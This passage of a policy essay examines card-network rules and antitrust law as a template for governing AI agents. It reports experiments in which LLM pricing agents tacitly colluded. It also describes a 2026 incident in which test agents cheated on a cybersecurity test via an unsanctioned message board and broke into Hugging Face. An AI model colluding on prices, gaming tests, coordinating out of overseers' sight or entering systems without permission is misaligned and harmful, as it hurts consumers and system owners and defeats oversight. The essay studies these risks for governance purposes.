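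On 1 August, Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denied that the company had evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites, and added that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network." In a reply quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), Valve said it had told its processors that it sold legal games, but they rejected this answer and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. Valve also said that Mastercard would not talk to it directly.

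Both accounts may be accurate. Mastercard can publish a broad rule and leave acquirers and processors to decide what it covers, so games can be removed without Mastercard having judged any of them. But Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases doesn't match the rule. Rule 5.12.7 bans illegal sales and any sale that Mastercard believes, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage its goodwill. The examples include offensive images without serious artistic value and "any other material that the Corporation deems unacceptable".

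Outside pressure can also loosen enforcement. In May 2026 Mastercard reminded acquirers that merchants could not sell e-cigarettes without US authorization. Several trade groups wrote to object, and in July Mastercard's general counsel, Hall (2026), replied that the company had temporarily paused fines to give acquirers more time to fix problems. Hall attributed the pause partly to new information about particular merchants. Still, the trade groups got a written explanation and a delay, while Valve, one of the world's largest game sellers, could not get a conversation with Mastercard.

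### The 2025 executive order

On 7 August 2025, six days after Mastercard's statement on games, President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", in which financial firms restrict services because of customers' political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the firms disfavour for political reasons. The order cited Operation Choke Point as an example of government pressure. It told bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticizing banks, to look for past cases of debanking and to punish them where appropriate. It also told the Small Business Administration to make its lenders identify and reinstate customers they had wrongly refused, including those refused payment processing.

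That October the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to write the ban on reputation risk into regulation. In December the Comptroller's office published preliminary findings that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including oil, firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment.

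The order is much less direct about card networks. Ten months after the order, the June 2026 edition of Mastercard's rules still allowed the company to refuse lawful sales that might damage its goodwill. A bank that wants to serve an unpopular but lawful merchant may therefore have its regulator's support and still face a fine from Mastercard.

### Too quick and too slow

Civil liberties groups and game developers argue that the networks act too readily against lawful activity, and the cases of WikiLeaks and the hidden games support that argument. Victims' lawyers and campaigners argue that the networks act too late against crime. The Pornhub case supports their argument, since both networks ended payments there only after a famous columnist wrote about the site.

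Vague rules explain the first complaint well. Suppose an acquirer earns $5,000 a year from a game shop and sees a 5% chance that Mastercard will object to something the shop sells and charge $200,000. The expected cost is $10,000, so the acquirer drops the shop or tells it to remove any games that Mastercard might object to. If clearer rules reduced the chance to 1%, the expected cost would be $2,000 and the acquirer would keep the shop without asking for changes. Game designer Naomi Clark told 404 Media that the problem with the 2025 bans was that nobody knew what the forbidden categories contained.

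The card networks were slow to act on Pornhub mainly because their main source of complaints was disputed charges. The victims of child sexual abuse material had not paid for anything, so they had no charge to dispute, and subscribers who had paid usually got what they wanted and had little reason to complain. Vagueness in the rules does not explain the delay well, since the material is illegal and no acquirer needed guidance on whether Mastercard would accept it. The networks' discretion played a smaller part, because nobody outside them could make them investigate sooner.

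An agent rulebook would need separate remedies for these failures. Precise definitions would make sponsors less likely to drop lawful agents. Suppose a rule banned agents from "harmful" purchases, and campaigners objected to an agent that ordered ammunition or abortion pills where they were legal. A nervous sponsor might drop the provider before anyone had decided whether the rule applied. But precise definitions would not reveal an agent that leaks patients' files, so the patients would need a way to complain.

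### Who would vote on rules for agents

In 2013, Nacha's then president, Jan Estep, defended the banks' monopoly on voting by saying that "they are the institutions where the buck stops" because they guarantee the payments. The principle is reasonable, but applying it to AI agents could produce a very different electorate, because Visa's current rule often holds the user responsible.

| Group | What it would probably want | Difficulty with giving it votes |
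|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Liability for the firms that deploy their models, and little disclosure | A few developers supply many of the other voters |
| Agent providers | Cheap compliance and, for the largest, standards that new rivals struggle to meet | They would be voting on their own punishments |
| Merchants | The right to refuse agents, and payment even when an agent errs | Large merchants can negotiate alone and may not speak for small ones |
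| Users | Easy refunds and low prices | They are too numerous to organize, and others would pay for false claims |
| Harmed third parties | A complaints process and compensation | Nobody knows who they are until the harm occurs |

Weighting votes by volume would favour the largest providers. A provider that handled 35% of agents' transactions could defeat any proposal that needed two-thirds of the weighted vote. Giving every group a veto would be worse, because merchants and providers could each block any rule that made them pay, and the existing rule would stay in force whoever it hurt. A more sensible approach would be to let the firms that run the system vote by simple majority, give users and third parties some of the seats, and allow a public body to reject the result.

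Payment systems have already tried several of these safeguards. Canada's main payments body, Payments Canada, must send new rules to the finance minister, who has 30 days to disallow them. It also has an advisory council for users of the system, as does Pay.UK, which runs Britain's main bank-transfer systems. These councils can warn the board about a bad rule but have no power to block it.

Publishing the rules has helped somewhat. Visa posts its rulebook and has a form for reporting violations, but it leaves out competitive information and some security details. Whoever runs an agent rulebook would also have good reason to withhold some details of its fraud checks, but no comparable reason to withhold waivers or the number of providers suspended.

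Canada also shows how outsiders can get rights inside a private rulebook. Visa requires its Canadian members to follow a card-industry code of conduct that the federal government wrote with merchants' complaints in mind. Among other things, merchants must get advance notice of fee increases and can leave their contracts without penalty when fees rise. A member that fails to certify its compliance can owe Visa C$100,000 a month (section 1.1.1.13).

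The payment networks' record is weakest on giving reasons and hearing appeals. Valve had to learn from its processors which rule it had supposedly broken, and only members can use the networks' internal appeals. Iceland's courts gave DataCell a remedy, but only because it had a contract with the acquirer that cut it off. An independent appeal for agent providers would be of little use unless the network also had to tell a suspended provider which rule it broke and what evidence the network relied on. People harmed by an agent should have the same right to appeal when the network decides not to act.

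## Antitrust cases against the networks and what they mean for an agent rulebook

A network that expels a business without giving reasons or hearing an appeal may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a rulebook is often an agreement among competitors. When the banks that owned Visa adopted a default interchange fee, thousands of competitors agreed on a price. If acquirers agreed to refuse every merchant on the MATCH list, they would be competitors agreeing on whom not to serve. A business that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses, so anyone drafting an agent rulebook needs to know which agreements courts have allowed.

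### Why some agreements among rivals are legal

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as plain price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the challenger to show that the agreement harms competition. This usually means proving that the group behind the agreement has market power, the ability to raise prices or shut out rivals without losing much business. The group can then argue that its rule makes the market work better, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive rule would have worked as well.

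In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a licence that let broadcasters play the songs of thousands of composers for a single fee. The television network CBS called this price-fixing. The Court declined to treat the fee as automatically illegal, because broadcasters could not bargain with every composer separately and no composer alone could offer such a licence. Card networks have defended their common fees with the same reasoning.

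A worthy purpose does not by itself justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to keep prices high because price wars lead to careless safety testing would probably lose for the same reason. They would do better to argue that a common safety test enlarges the market, since shops that cannot tell safe agents from dangerous ones may turn them all away.

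### When a private body may shut someone out

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to disconnect the private telephone lines that Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, used to trade with them, and would not tell him why. Federal law required the Exchange to police its members, and the Supreme Court accepted that this duty could justify some collective refusals to deal. But the Court held the Exchange liable because it could have done its duty and still given Silver notice, reasons and a hearing.

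The Court narrowed this lesson in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make an expulsion illegal, and that courts should presume harm only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something competitors need. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative as a non-member, but without a member's share of the profits.

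The Court's test comes close to describing a bottleneck service. Expulsion therefore carries the most legal risk where it works best as a punishment.

Certification can exclude a firm just as effectively. Radiant Burners, which made gas burners, alleged that the American Gas Association had denied it a seal of approval through tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its burners. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. The alleged arrangement was structured much like the plan that some attendees proposed at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium, under which uncertified agents could lose access to payment networks.

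*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose when Indian Head, which made plastic conduit for electrical wiring, sought the National Fire Protection Association's approval for it in a model code that many governments adopt as law. Competing makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. They broke none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused them the immunity that protects lobbying of governments and let stand a verdict of $3.8 million before tripling. The Court reasoned that private standards are tolerable only if fair procedures keep firms with a financial interest from biasing them.

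The standard-setter can be liable too. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had used the society's name to suggest that a company's boiler safety device was unsafe. One of the volunteers worked for a rival that dominated the market for such devices. The Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing.

### Five challenges to card-network rules

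NaBanco, a Florida company that processed card payments for merchants, argued that Visa's default interchange fee was a price fixed by competing banks. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1986, and Visa kept the fee. The court treated cards as competing with cash and cheques, which made Visa appear to have little market power. It also accepted that a default fee was a reasonable substitute for separate negotiations between each pair of banks. With Visa's present 14,500 institutions, there would be about 105 million possible pairs.

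*SCFC v. Visa* was about membership. Visa's bylaws barred companies that issued certain rival cards. Sears, which owned Discover, bought the assets of a failed Utah savings bank that had been a Visa member and planned to issue Visa cards through it. A jury sided with Sears, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 1994, which allowed Visa to keep Sears out. The court looked at competition among the thousands of card issuers and found no evidence that consumers would suffer without one more. It also accepted Visa's argument that Sears would be profiting from a network its rivals had built.

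The rules in *United States v. Visa* restricted member banks, which could issue both Visa and Mastercard but not American Express or Discover. The Justice Department sued in 1998, arguing that this deprived the smaller networks of issuers because no large bank would give up Visa and Mastercard to work with one of them. This time the courts looked at competition among networks, where Visa and Mastercard together had about 73% of card spending. An appeals court upheld a ban on the exclusivity rules in 2003, and banks soon began to issue American Express cards. Visa and Mastercard later settled damages suits by American Express and Discover for up to $6.8 billion.

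These two decisions suggest that a network may sometimes refuse to admit a rival as a member but should not stop its members from helping that rival. They also show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the judge examines thousands of issuers or a handful of networks.

*Ohio v. American Express* (2018) concerned a ban on steering, or encouraging customers to use a cheaper card. For example, a shop that accepted American Express could not offer a discount for paying with Visa. The government and several states argued that the ban let American Express raise merchants' fees without losing business, and it had raised them 20 times in five years. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that proof of higher merchant fees was not enough. Because every card payment serves both a merchant and a cardholder, the challengers had to show harm to the two groups taken together, and cardholders had received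 richer rewards. American Express kept its rule, although Visa and Mastercard had already agreed to relax theirs in a settlement. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the fee increases were direct evidence of harm and that the majority had made such cases needlessly hard to prove.

The Justice Department's debit case, filed in September 2024, accuses Visa of monopolizing the US debit market, where it carries more than 60% of payments. Since 2011, US law has required debit cards to work on at least two unaffiliated networks. Since July 2023, the Federal Reserve has also required issuers to ensure this for online payments, according to a Visa filing reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Merchants should be able to choose the cheaper network, but the department alleges that Visa's volume contracts make that choice too expensive.

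In a hypothetical example, a retailer has 10 million debit payments, 6 million of which can only go through Visa. Visa charges 5 cents per payment if it gets all of them and 8 cents otherwise. Sending everything to Visa costs $500,000. If the retailer moves the other 4 million to a rival, it still pays Visa $480,000, so the rival has to charge less than half a cent per payment to win any business.

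The department also alleges that Visa paid technology companies not to build competing systems. Visa calls the suit meritless. A judge refused to dismiss it in June 2025. Private plaintiffs in a parallel case filed an *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026) in February.

The networks have continued to face claims that their rules are agreements among banks, even after selling shares to the public. In 2015 an appeals court let ATM operators and customers pursue such a claim over withdrawal-fee rules adopted when banks owned the networks. A judge dismissed the operators' class action in September 2026, according to Law360's *Visa, Mastercard Get ATM Fee Antitrust Case Tossed*.

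### What a merchant pays on a $100 sale

Interchange on Visa and Mastercard purchases averaged 2.36% in the United States in 2025, according to Merchants Payments Coalition figures in BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). At that rate, the issuer gets $2.36 on a $100 pair of shoes. If the network charges 14 cents and the acquirer keeps 40 cents, the shop pays $2.90 in fees and receives $97.10. The issuer may return $1.50 of its share to the shopper as a reward. A customer who pays cash usually pays the same price but gets no reward.

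Governments have capped some of these fees.

| Card | Interchange on a sale of 100 dollars or euros |
|---|---|
| Average US card in the coalition's figures, 2025 | $2.36 |
| Standard US consumer credit card, under the proposed settlement | $1.25 at most |
| US debit card from a bank with at least $10 billion in assets | 27 cents at most |
| Consumer credit card in the European Union | 30 euro cents at most |
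| Consumer debit card in the European Union | 20 euro cents at most |

The US debit cap dates from 2011 and the European caps from 2015. Opponents have challenged the US cap both as too high and as too low. A North Dakota judge ruled in 2025 that the Federal Reserve had set it unlawfully high, but left it in force during an appeal.

An Illinois law due to start on 1 July 2026 would ban charging interchange on taxes and tips. On a $100 restaurant bill that includes $8 of tax and a $15 tip, it would save the restaurant about 54 cents at the average interchange rate. Constantine Cannon's *Payments News Update* (2026) reports that banks challenged the law in court and that a federal bank regulator submitted a rule in April to override it. It also reports that Illinois's attorney general replied in the banks' appeal that the law does not limit what national banks charge their own customers.

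### The networks' defence

The legal scholar William Baxter gave the classic defence of interchange in 1983. A card payment needs both the shopper and the shop to agree to it, and the costs may not fall where the benefits do. If paying by card is worth 30 cents to the shopper and $1.50 to the shop, while the issuer's costs are $1 and the acquirer's are 40 cents, the payment creates $1.80 of value for $1.40. But if the issuer charged the shopper its full $1, she would use cash instead. If the acquirer pays the issuer an interchange fee of 70 cents, the shopper can pay 30 cents and the shop $1.10, and neither the shopper nor the shop is worse off.

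Payments consultant Eric Grover makes a similar point in Digital Transactions, calling interchange critical to balancing participation on both sides. Baxter's theory is a good argument for allowing some transfer between banks, but it does not show that $2.36 is the right amount. A shop that would lose $25 of profit if the shopper went next door will accept a $2.90 charge even when the card is worth only $1.50 to it. European shoppers have also kept using cards with interchange capped much lower. ACH reaches every US bank account without a percentage fee, though it gives payers less protection.

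The networks have a much better defence of their common rules. A shop can take a card from a bank it has never heard of because one rulebook governs payment, fraud and disputes for every issuer. An agent rulebook could likewise let a shop deal with an unfamiliar agent. This benefit would justify a shared format for recording what users have authorized, for instance, but not an agreement on what agent providers charge.

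### Two decades of merchant litigation

In 2005, merchants sued Visa, Mastercard and large banks over interchange fees. An appeals court overturned a settlement of about $7 billion in 2016 because the merchants in the class had conflicting interests and inadequate representation. The claims for past damages then settled separately for about $5.5 billion. *Visa-mastercard payouts inch forward* (Dautner, 2026) reports that by 30 June 2026 the administrator had paid out only $418.9 million, and more than 40,000 submissions had gone to a court official for review.

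The dispute over future fees and rules is still open. A judge rejected one settlement in June 2024, partly because it treated some merchants better than others. The networks and the merchants' representatives proposed another in November 2025. It would lower average credit interchange by 0.1 percentage point for five years, cap the rate on standard consumer cards at 1.25%, and let merchants refuse whole categories of cards, such as premium rewards cards. It would also give merchants more freedom to add surcharges (Visa lists these terms in its statement on the case).

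Press reports value the settlement at $38 billion or even $200 billion, but it has no cash fund. In *Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Settlement*, Levine (2026) explains that the $38 billion is an expert's estimate of merchants' savings through 2031, and that merchants cannot opt out. The promised cut of 0.1 percentage point is worth about $5 billion a year, which is small compared with the $118.8 billion in interchange fees in 2025 and less than the $7.6 billion by which those fees grew from 2024 to 2025.

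The right to refuse premium cards may also be of little use to merchants. In Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard to Cut Fees, Let Retailers Reject Certain Cards*, an analyst predicts that few merchants will risk annoying customers by refusing these cards. A merchant that accepts a category of cards must still take every bank's cards in it, so it cannot push banks to compete on fees by threatening to refuse one bank's cards.

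Judge Brian Cogan gave the settlement preliminary approval on 9 June 2026, after asking whether it was the best deal available given what merchants might win or lose at trial (PaymentsJournal, *The Visa and Mastercard Merchant Settlement Is Back on the Table*). Walmart and the National Retail Federation are among its opponents. The networks were still seeking final approval in mid-November (Radar Digital, *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*), and analysts expect an appeal (Adams, 2026, *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*). Other merchants have already sued over fees charged since early 2019 (PYMNTS).

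About 65 large merchants, including Nike and Amtrak, left the class to sue in New York, and the last of them settled in April 2026, according to Payments Dive. An agent start-up that a network wrongly excluded could not afford a case like that, and would probably close long before a verdict.

### May Amazon shut out a shopping agent?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first appeals-court decision on whether a platform can use hacking law to exclude an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out.

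The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on where to click. Because Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian hacking law. Amazon had also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court found this weak evidence of harm. It added that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

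The decision is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider's servers contact the website directly, might still break those laws. The court also left open claims for breach of contract.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. The case against Perplexity is back in the trial court, and neither side has yet won on the merits.

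Contract law is an awkward way for Amazon to stop Meta, because the conditions cited in Amazon's pop-up message to Muse users are ones "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon could close a customer's account, or claim that the agent's provider induced the customer to break the contract. Card networks avoid this problem by getting providers to sign up to their rules.

Perplexity has argued that Amazon's ban is meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon has its own shopping assistants, but US antitrust law gives a single company wide freedom to choose its trading partners, and even a monopolist rarely has a duty to help a competitor. If Amazon, Walmart and Target agreed to admit only the agents on a common list, their case would be much harder to defend.

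### Registries, safety rules and expulsion

Visa's directory of verified agents raises the same issue. Visa alone decides whom to list, so a rejected provider would have to prove either that Visa is a monopolist abusing its power or that the listing rules amount to an agreement with the banks. If issuers and merchants all promised to refuse unlisted agents, the case would look more like *Radiant Burners*. FBT Gibbons expects courts will eventually have to ask whether companies that control agents' access are exercising market power.

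*American Express* might help a registry that also carries payments, because a provider complaining of high fees would have to consider the benefits to shoppers and merchants together. A registry that only certifies agents would have a weaker claim to that treatment, since it does not join the two sides in a single transaction.

Safety rules can exclude small firms without mentioning them. Suppose every provider must buy a $2 million annual audit. A provider that handles 100 million purchases a year pays 2 cents per purchase, while one that handles a million pays $2 per purchase. If each earns 50 cents per purchase, the audit costs the large provider 4% of its earnings and the small one four times its earnings. The rule may still be justified if small providers' agents are just as dangerous. But large providers would have an obvious motive to vote for it, and a court could ask whether a cheaper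 test for providers with few users would have prevented the same harm.

Collective expulsion is the hardest case. An agreement among sponsors to refuse every blacklisted provider could close the gap that weakens the MATCH list, but it would also be a group boycott, and its legality may depend on whether an expelled provider has other ways to make purchases. Expulsion from one registry is a setback while the provider's agents can still type card numbers into checkout pages, but it could put the provider out of business as more issuers follow JPMorgan Chase in blocking such purchases.

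### Designs that lower the risk

Sponsors could share facts about a provider, such as 4,000 confirmed purchases above users' limits, and each decide for itself whether to accept that provider. Courts have long been more tolerant of competitors that exchange warnings about fraud than of those that agree on a response. A rulebook could require sponsors to refuse a provider only for grave violations that an independent panel has confirmed. Some bad providers would then find a careless sponsor, so this approach would work only if that sponsor had to pay for the damage.

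The body that runs the rulebook should publish its admission criteria and accept anyone who meets them. Criteria that measure results, such as how often an agent exceeds its user's spending limit, are safer than a requirement to use one company's software. Sponsors should also remain free to serve providers registered with a rival body, since Visa and Mastercard lost in court in 2003 over their exclusivity rules.

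Letting expelled providers appeal would also protect the network, as long as the people who hear the appeal do not compete with the provider. After *Northwest*, a hearing is not always legally required, but it produces a record the network can use to show it had a legitimate reason for the expulsion.

Whoever writes the rules should not sell agents or earn more when certain agents succeed. Visa does not meet this standard because it collects fees when agents pay with its tokens and has a reason to distrust agents that use stablecoins. A separate standards body could have its own staff and budget and limit the votes of any one industry. It could also bar new members from voting for their first six months, which would have stopped the steel companies in *Allied Tube* from packing the meeting with new members.

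A standards body can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't prevent private suits. Under a 2004 law, a standards body that follows open and balanced procedures and notifies the government can limit its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages, but the law doesn't protect the companies that take part. Full immunity would require legislation and government supervision.

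## Extending the model to conduct outside payments

An AI agent can delete a company's files or send a patient's records to a stranger without spending a cent. A rulebook for that kind of conduct could not rely on card payments. It would have to recreate the conditions that let Visa and Mastercard punish businesses they have never dealt with:

- A bottleneck service. A shop that loses card acceptance loses many of its customers.
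- Lasting identity. The MATCH list names a dropped merchant's owners for five years, so a new company name is often not enough.
- A victim who complains. Cardholders see charges on their statements and want their money back.
- A sponsor able to pay. An acquirer has capital, and the network can demand collateral.
- Harm small enough to price. A bad sale usually costs what the goods cost, and a bank can refund it.

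None of these holds perfectly for cards. Transaction laundering undermines the second, for example, and thinly capitalized acquirers weaken the fourth. But all five hold to a fair degree for cards, while some are nearly absent for AI agents.

### Something a provider cannot do without

To punish a provider whose agents keep entering other companies' accounts, a network has to take away a service the provider depends on, and the firm that supplies that service has to cooperate.

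| Service | What its loss would do | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Stops any agent that relies on that developer's model | Switch to another developer or an open-weight model |
| Cloud computing | Stops agents that run on rented servers | Rent elsewhere, or run a smaller agent on a laptop |
| Web-security firms that check agents' signatures | Shuts agents out of the websites those firms protect | Pose as a human visitor, or use other sites |
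| App stores | Cuts off many phone users | Offer the agent through a website, or sell it to businesses |
| Payments | Stops purchases by card | Pay in stablecoins, or do work that needs no purchases |

Outside payments, control over access to AI models is the strongest candidate for enforcing rules on agents. A model developer can cut off a customer within minutes, and it has some evidence of what went wrong because the customer's requests pass through its servers. But the developer has a financial reason to keep the customer, and it may sell competing agents, which would make any refusal of access look suspicious under antitrust law.

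Open-weight models are a larger gap, because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and nobody can take the copies back. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs on their own computer, and that auditing cloud companies may achieve little if many users modify and run agents themselves.

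Alternatively, websites, banks and employers could refuse unregistered agents, which works whichever model an agent uses. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Law at the Speed of AI* that organizations admit only registered agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites build a separate interface for agents, which could be faster than the pages people use and so give agents a reason to prefer it. The website could close this interface in an emergency without shutting out human visitors.

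Websites have difficulty recognizing agents that use the interface built for people. CAPTCHAs are unreliable, and an agent that works through its user's own browser, as Perplexity's does on Amazon, looks much like the user. Chan and colleagues warn that separate interfaces for agents may be harder to introduce once agents can use ordinary web pages well.

Some payments also bypass payment networks, as x402 shows. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to try out finance on blockchains first, because ordinary banks require identity checks.

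No service on the list is a bottleneck for every agent. A combination comes closest, in which model providers can cut off agents that need the best models and websites can refuse the rest. But an agent that sends spam from a laptop needs neither the best models nor access to those websites.

### Who or what to expel

Expulsion is a weak penalty if the provider can return the next day under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001 for people who trade online under pseudonyms. When new names are free, people have to treat every newcomer with suspicion, so honest newcomers suffer because cheats can start again.

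Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply the idea to AI agents. In their model a good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. One remedy is a stake, or bond, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. If the cost of tying up the money is ignored, the stake that makes a theft no better than one period of honest work is:

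Stake = amount the agent could steal − honest fees − cost of a new identity

Suppose an agent handles $100,000 of clients' money a month, could steal $80,000 of it, earns $5,000 a month in fees and can get a new identity for $1,000. The bond has to be $74,000. If a new identity would earn nothing for a year while it rebuilt its reputation, the thief would also give up $60,000 in later fees, and a $14,000 bond would be enough. Durable identity is therefore a cheap substitute for a large bond. The bond also has to grow with the agent's business, because an agent that handles more money can steal more.

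Public reputation scores are a poor substitute for either. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on blockchains and recording clients' feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports widespread manipulation by people using fake identities on all three blockchains it examined. A single feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation, and it cost between about a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents.

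The usual proposal is to tie each agent to a person or company with a verified identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that if an agent then has 500 glowing reviews from agents with the same owner, other people's agents can ignore those reviews. The owner's name need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if, for example, a victim sues. They also warn that less anonymity could expose whistleblowers and put some people in danger.

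China's national identity system for agents shows both the power of this approach and its risk. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), an online platform cannot ban the person behind an agent, because he can register another agent that the platform will not recognize as his. The registry can cut off all his agents without revealing his name, but it can also link everything they do into a single profile. The paper raises the questions of who may order such a ban and what appeal the person would have, which card networks have answered badly for merchants.

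Even with perfect records, a network has to decide what to expel. Suppose 3,000 providers use the same model, and a fault sometimes makes it carry on after a user tells it to stop. Shutting down the running copy that caused harm achieves nothing, since the provider can start another in seconds. Expelling that provider leaves 2,999 others with the same fault. Expelling the model deals with the fault but also cuts off providers that added their own safeguards.

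The sanction should depend on the cause of the misconduct. An owner who builds agents to steal should lose the right to register any agent, and a provider that ignored warnings should lose its own registration. If agents share a fault that comes from their model, the network should suspend the affected version until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem, much as aviation regulators ground a type of aircraft. The developer would have to pass a test for that specific fault. Otherwise, it could evade the suspension by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

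### Collusion that nobody reports

Suppose two hotels let AI agents set their room rates. In a competitive market both would charge $100. Each agent learns that if it cuts its price, the other will follow, so both stay at $122. Nobody disputes the payment, because the guest gets the room she booked at the price she agreed to and the hotels are happy with the higher rate.

The agents don't need to communicate. Suppose each hotel earns $100 a day at the high price. An agent that undercuts its rival earns $150 for one day, but the rival then cuts its own price, and both earn $70 a day from then on. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Staying at the high price pays if:

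δ ≥ (150 − 100) ÷ (150 − 70) = 0.625

Any seller that values tomorrow's dollar at 62.5 cents or more will keep the price up.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. Instructions to maximize profit over a longer or shorter period made them patient or impatient.

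| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was fragile in these experiments, which is reassuring for markets with many different sellers but less so for a town with two or three hotels that buy the same pricing software. Sellers may also make collusion more stable without intending to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents colluded more steadily after a system rewrote their instructions to raise profits, and that this behavior carried over to markets they had not trained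 in. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that harmless-looking changes in wording can substantially alter market outcomes. Anthropic says that one of its Claude models made excuses for price-fixing in a business test after earlier calling the practice unethical.

Sponsors would have no reason to report matching prices, because their clients would be making more money. Antitrust law offers limited help, since US courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they punish rivals for charging the same price.

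The network would have to look for such collusion itself, for instance by running pricing agents in a simulated market before registering them. Keppo and colleagues argue that measuring prices is currently the only feasible way to detect it, because nobody can reliably read the agents' motives. Their agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so a rule could require such an instruction, but sellers would have a reason to weaken it. The network should also avoid pushing sellers toward the same algorithm and data, since differences in both made collusion harder.

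### Losses without a price

Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", something like chargebacks for agents' actions other than payments. A rollback might restore a database that an agent has altered. They acknowledge that some harm is impossible to undo. For example, once strangers have read 2,000 medical files, a hospital cannot reverse the disclosure. Easy reversal also gives developers and users less reason to supervise their agents.

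A sponsor, whether a bank, an insurer or a larger firm, must price the risk before vouching for anyone. If one task in a million causes a $200 million loss, the expected loss is $200 per task; at one in ten million, it is $20. An agent charging $5 per task could not cover either amount, and a sponsor would need millions of trouble-free tasks to learn which estimate was closer to the true rate. Like a thinly capitalized acquirer, a sponsor with only $10 million to lose would have less reason to care about such a loss.

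### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. According to The Decoder, they wanted solutions to a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack. An internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

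It is easy to write the relevant rule, which is that an agent must not enter a computer system without the owner's permission. A complaints system also needs victims like Hugging Face, which has its own systems to protect and the expertise to explain what happened to them.

Almost every other part of the model fails here. A rulebook modelled on card networks binds firms that want to connect to its members, but these agents had no customers and were not part of a service OpenAI was offering. The rule would have applied only if developers had to register internal tests in which agents might reach the internet. OpenAI was also the developer, provider and user, so no outside sponsor had money at risk or a reason to ask how well OpenAI had isolated the test.

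A complaint ratio would not have caught the break-in either. If OpenAI's agents performed 50 million tasks that month (an invented figure), 700 bad ones would be 0.0014%, far below any limit the card networks use. The network would have to count the break-in as one serious event.

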